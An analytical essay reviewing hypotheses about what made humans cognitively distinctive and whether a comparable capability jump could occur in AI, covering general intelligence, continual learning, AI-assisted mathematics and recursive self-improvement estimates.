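Most of these hypotheses are older than modern language models, and few of their supporters made predictions about these models in advance. The second column of the table therefore gives what each hypothesis would reasonably have led us to expect. In the last column, "a little" means a change in confidence such as from 30% to 40%, and "moderately" means one such as from 30% to 50%. Several of the hypotheses could be true together.

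| Hypothesis about the human threshold | What it predicts for language models | What researchers found | How far to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small change gave people a better general way of reasoning (Yudkowsky) | Without a similar change in design, more training on text gives only shallow abilities | Transformers came to solve open problems after more text and reasoning training, but they need far more text than a child | A little against |
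| Selection began to favour the relevant skills only lately (Christiano) | Abilities grow steadily while developers select for them, and jump when selection turns to a neglected skill | Mostly steady growth, with a jump in mathematics after reasoning training | A little towards the general claim about selection, hardly at all on human history |
| People have more general mental capacity (Cantlon and Piantadosi) | Bigger networks gain many abilities without a new design | This happened with text, but large networks trained on video or games stayed narrow | A little towards capacity as one cause, a little against it as the only one |
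| People acquired an inner system for nested structures (*Large language models are not about natural language*) | A learner without built-in language machinery fails to master grammar, though supporters consider models irrelevant | Models mastered grammar, with much more text than a child hears | A little against the need for such machinery, hardly at all on whether people have it |
| Words gave individual minds new abstractions (Lupyan and colleagues) | Training on language gives broader abilities than training on other data | Text-trained models are much broader, but nobody has run a properly matched comparison | Moderately towards language being able to do this, a little towards its having done so in our ancestors |
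| Language and social learning opened access to accumulated knowledge (Henrich, Pope) | Abilities depend on recorded knowledge and methods as well as on fluency | Small models trained on simple stories were fluent but narrow, and documents that demonstrate methods helped with mathematics | Moderately towards this for people today, a little towards it as the original threshold |
| Several capacities came together (Arnon and colleagues) | A system can benefit from a finished language without the capacities needed to create one | Models do this, but the other hypotheses allow it too | Hardly at all, since the good evidence comes from genes, animals and new sign languages |

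## Could one further capability produce a comparable jump in AI?

The human jump is not firm evidence for or against a comparable jump in AI. The case for another large step therefore depends on what today's models lack. Some writers think the models lack general intelligence altogether, while others think they lack something more specific.

### Is general intelligence all or nothing?

Thane Ruthenis argues in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* that a system either has general intelligence or doesn't. Ruthenis compares this to Turing-completeness, the ability to carry out any computation given enough time and memory. Very little is needed to make a system Turing-complete, but a system that falls just short can never do certain computations. Ruthenis thinks people have a comparable ability to form a model of any new kind of thing, from a particle to a market, and to use it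 in pursuing a goal. In a later comment, Ruthenis adds that a system needs both abilities, because a representation of a new environment would be useless to a system that could act only on fixed habits.

On this view, LLMs only look general. A model told that "vulpnftj" equals −1 and asked for 3 + vulpnftj answers 2, although it has almost certainly never seen that variable. Ruthenis suggests that it puts the new name into a ready-made procedure for equations, which belongs to a broader procedure for mathematics, and so on. Training built these procedures, and the finished model can fill in their blanks but can't make new procedures. People have written so much that it is hard to find a problem for which the model has no procedure.

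If language models perform as well as they do without general intelligence, a design that had it might go far beyond people within a single training run. Ruthenis calls this possibility an "agency overhang". Such a system could use all of human culture at once, so it would not need centuries to build its own.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes a similar forecast in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He thinks there is an undiscovered "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that brains have and LLMs lack. Humans learned farming, computing and rocketry without any change to the brain's design, so an AI with this core could learn a new job without anyone adapting it. Byrnes guesses that such a system could be trained to human level on a single gaming graphics card. He answers the objection that somebody would have found the core by now by saying that people can be slow to find simple ideas, such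 as putting wheels on suitcases.

The analogy with Turing-completeness is weaker than it looks, because Turing-completeness is all-or-nothing only because its definition sets no limit on time or memory, and these account for much of the difference between good and bad reasoners. If the threshold is formal in this way, LLMs may already have crossed it, given what Merrill and Sabharwal proved about transformers that write out their steps. Ruthenis could reply that training may never find the weights needed to cross it.

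The view is also hard to test, because Ruthenis allows that the core of general intelligence might form in a model with little visible effect at first. Ruthenis's *A Bear Case*, from March 2025, is easier to check. It predicts that reinforcement learning won't generalise far beyond subjects where answers are easy to verify, and that reports of innovations by AI will turn out to be misleading or cherry-picked. Ruthenis also expected mathematics to remain unsolved, and conceded that solving it "might invalidate the rest of my predictions". Much of mathematics is still open, but the computer-checked proofs of 2026 are real innovations. The prediction about innovations was therefore wrong in mathematics, though the one about reinforcement learning has held up better.

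### Learning that lasts

The gap people name most often is continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training ends. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares a model that loses everything at the end of a conversation to a person with amnesia. It notes that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave the lack of continual learning as his first reason for expecting human-level AI later than many people at the leading companies do. Developers can't simply train a model on each day's events, because new training tends to overwrite old knowledge. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that the brain divides this work between the hippocampus, which stores new memories quickly and keeps them fairly separate, and the neocortex, which changes slowly.

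Byrnes argues in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026) that notes can't replace changes to the weights. Suppose developers remove everything related to linear algebra from a model's training text, then put several linear algebra textbooks in its prompt. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail at tricky problems that go beyond the books. A student has to understand matrices before eigenvectors make sense, and she spends weeks building up such ideas while her brain changes. The model's weights stay the same, so for every new token it has to make sense of the textbooks, and any notes it has written, again in one pass through its layers.

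One reader replied that a model could learn, through reinforcement, to write explanations that its early layers can absorb quickly. The reader also said that AI research may not require learning on this scale, since the training text already covers most of the necessary theory. Nobody has run the experiment. A similar one could use a model trained only on text from before 1913, with quantum mechanics in place of linear algebra, but the existing model of this kind may be too weak for a failure to be strong evidence.

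Researchers are working on both routes. Readers of Byrnes's essay point to Doc-to-LoRA, which the company Sakana AI released in February 2026. It uses a second network to convert new material directly into a small set of weight changes. Byrnes doesn't count this as continual learning in his sense. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* that the field mostly treats continual learning as a matter of managing what is in the prompt. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that a long prompt and a good memory system can replace weight changes for most practical purposes.

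There is some evidence for the second route. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a public set of ARC games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as much output, when the software kept the model's reasoning between actions and condensed old material instead of deleting it. Part of the apparent gap therefore came from a fault in the software around the model. But a game is much shorter than a career, and absorbing a fact is harder than storing it. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* introduces a test of absorbing facts, which includes giving up outdated beliefs and combining a new fact with older knowledge.

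### Few examples and long projects

People can learn to drive in a few dozen hours. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* doubts that models learn nearly as efficiently, even within a prompt, because they struggled with ARC puzzles that people solve from a couple of examples. That evidence is out of date, since the best models now work out the ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer actions than most people. Models still need vastly more text in training than a child hears. Closing that gap would help most in subjects with little data, but it might only let models acquire existing abilities from less data.

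The other common candidate is the ability to work independently for long periods. *My AI Opinions* lists confusion, hallucination and a lack of initiative among the models' remaining weaknesses. It also cites measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which the length of the tasks models can complete has grown exponentially. METR (2026) warned in June that its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust, and judged that the model would not make fully automated AI research possible. If the trend is real, models are gradually becoming more independent and may gain this ability without a jump.

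### The case that no threshold remains

Critics of the all-or-nothing view think the difference between people and apes needs no special explanation. Many animals learn from experience, form abstractions and plan. The human brain has the same main parts as other mammals' brains, and a person who grew up without language or culture would be a clever animal. On this account, the difference comes from general learning methods, more brain capacity and accumulated knowledge. Language models already have a general learning method and the accumulated knowledge, so no comparable jump would remain.

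In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Pope doubts that AI research has any hidden resource like the one culture released, which supports this view. Together these are good arguments against assuming that people have a special ingredient that AI must copy, but they don't rule out a better learning method. The transformer was one, and a child's ability to learn from so little text suggests that others exist.

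In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander accepts for the sake of argument that human-level AI needs a new design, and asks how soon one might arrive. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb under which something that has lasted $a$ years has a chance of

$$\frac{a}{a+t}$$

of lasting another $t$. The transformer had gone nine years without an equally important successor, which gives an even chance of one within nine years and a 25% chance within three. For an advance as large as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the 25% point is about five years away.

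The result depends heavily on which past advances count as equally important. If reasoning models, which date from 2024, counted, the 25% point would be only eight months away. Alexander also expects a new design to start where LLMs stop improving and continue at about the same rate, because companies won't risk switching while the old method still works. The new design would then prevent a slowdown rather than cause a jump.

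### Will progress slow at the edge of human knowledge?

The culture overhang argument implies a slowdown. People have spent generations simplifying, naming and organizing their discoveries so that others can learn them. A model trained on the results should therefore advance quickly until it knows roughly what people know, and then make the easy discoveries nearby. After that, progress would slow because the model would have to find things out without earlier teachers' help.

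The counter-argument is that having access to knowledge is different from being able to use it. GPT-3's training text contained good and bad arguments on a wide range of subjects, but the model got little out of either. A model slightly better at judging ideas might get far more from the same text. *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* uses Einstein as an example. It claims that he was only somewhat better than other physicists at some kinds of thinking but made key discoveries much faster than all of them combined. One person's career is weak evidence, but the general idea is plausible.

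Suppose a library holds a million results, and one pair in a billion would yield a discovery if combined. There are about 500 billion pairs, so about 500 would yield discoveries. A judge that wrongly approves one worthless pair in a thousand would also approve about 500 million false leads. At one mistake in a million, it would still approve about 500,000. A small gain in judgement would therefore lead to these discoveries only if something else could discard the false leads with little effort.

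In mathematics, a proof checker can do that, and models have not slowed down on reaching the limits of what people know. They disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture and refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* describes how a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics used ChatGPT to get a proof by a method that no human had thought of. Willison (2026) reports that OpenAI solved ten problems, each for less than $2,000, on which the main result had not improved for at least a decade. He points out that OpenAI didn't disclose how many other problems it had tried and failed to solve.

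Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) notes that AI's greatest successes had come from Erdős's questions, so they might have reflected something unusual about those problems. October's refutation in a different field makes that less likely. A defender of the overhang argument could still call all these discoveries "nearby", but the word would then cover problems that experts had failed to solve for decades.

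Checkable rewards probably let models keep improving where human text ran out. A model can't learn from existing text whether a new proof is right, but a checker can verify the proof even if no person knows the answer. One reader of Pope's earlier essay had suggested that stable autonomous learning might cause a sudden jump in language models, as it did for the game-playing system AlphaZero, which became superhuman within days. Another replied that such learning would matter mainly if data ran out. The mathematical results fit both comments, though larger models and longer reasoning could have contributed alongside reinforcement learning. If rewards are the main cause, the predicted slowdown should still appear where answers are hard to check. Reasoning training's negligible effect on fiction writing is weak evidence for this.

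### AI systems that build on each other's work

Human knowledge grew because each generation built on what the last one had found. AI systems might similarly advance without a dramatic new ability, if they have enough ordinary abilities for each system to help make a better successor. They also have an advantage over people, because developers can copy a trained model exactly, whereas a teacher can pass on only what words and demonstrations convey.

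AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes this loop and notes that full automation of it often goes by the name recursive self-improvement. Whether the loop accelerates depends on two things. Suppose that the first improvement takes time $T$, that each one makes research $s$ times faster, and that each makes the next equal improvement $d$ times harder to find. Improvement number $n$ then takes

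$$T\left(\frac{d}{s}\right)^{n-1}.$$

With $T$ at 12 months, $s = 2$ and $d = 1.5$, successive improvements take 12, 9 and 6.75 months, and the infinite series would add up to four years. With $d = 3$, they take 12, 18 and 27 months, so progress slows even though AI is doing more and more of the work. Real progress would hit physical limits long before the series ended. But a closed loop could matter more than any single ability, because a small change in $s$ or $d$ can turn a slowdown into an acceleration.

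The best evidence on the current speed of AI progress comes from METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. It also notes that outsiders can't check the 80% estimate because Anthropic, which commissioned the report, redacted the most useful evidence for it.

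In *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, Linch (2026) argues that the doubling understates how much faster the research itself has become, because AI assistance does not directly supply more chips or data. If progress depended equally on research work and computing power, and grew with the square root of each, doubling progress through research alone would take four times as much research work. By the same arithmetic, a fixed supply of chips could hold back the loop.

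It is less clear how much people still contribute. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes a model that carried out a later stage of another model's training after a fairly vague request. It also reports Anthropic's statement that people make only a single-digit percentage of decisions about direction, though Anthropic said in June that full self-improvement had not happened. AISI, by contrast, says people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

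Tests of invention have gone less well. When the AI company Prime Intellect compared research agents without internet access, none produced a fundamentally new method. In Epoch AI's test, two models failed to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. In a Princeton project that MINT Research describes, agents wrote papers on questions that human researchers had already studied, and those researchers rejected the papers. The agents could do the engineering but struggled with other parts of research. These tests used publicly available models, and AI companies' internal models may be better.

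Some agents already pass improvements on to later versions of themselves. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026) describes one, ELITE, that raised its score on a programming test from 60.0% to 85.6% by changing the software around its model, not the model itself. But accumulating records doesn't by itself create a culture. A comment on *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* compares training on raw work logs to giving a schoolchild the lab notebooks of a million graduate students. People had to turn such notebooks into papers, reviews and textbooks before others could learn much from them. AI systems would have to do the same with their own work and decide which results were worth keeping.

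Good tools also speed up research, so a year of faster progress would not be enough to show that AI has crossed a threshold. Better evidence would be a series of equal improvements, each taking less time than the last, while computing power and the number of human researchers stayed the same. The speed-up should disappear if people took the AI systems out of the process, and the gains should extend to work that no program can check. The case would be stronger if the systems also began to choose research questions that people later found worthwhile. Ruthenis's threshold would require different evidence, found inside a model. Researchers would look for a compact new mechanism, like an induction head but with far broader effects. Removing it should leave the model unable to handle unfamiliar problems but keep its stored knowledge intact.
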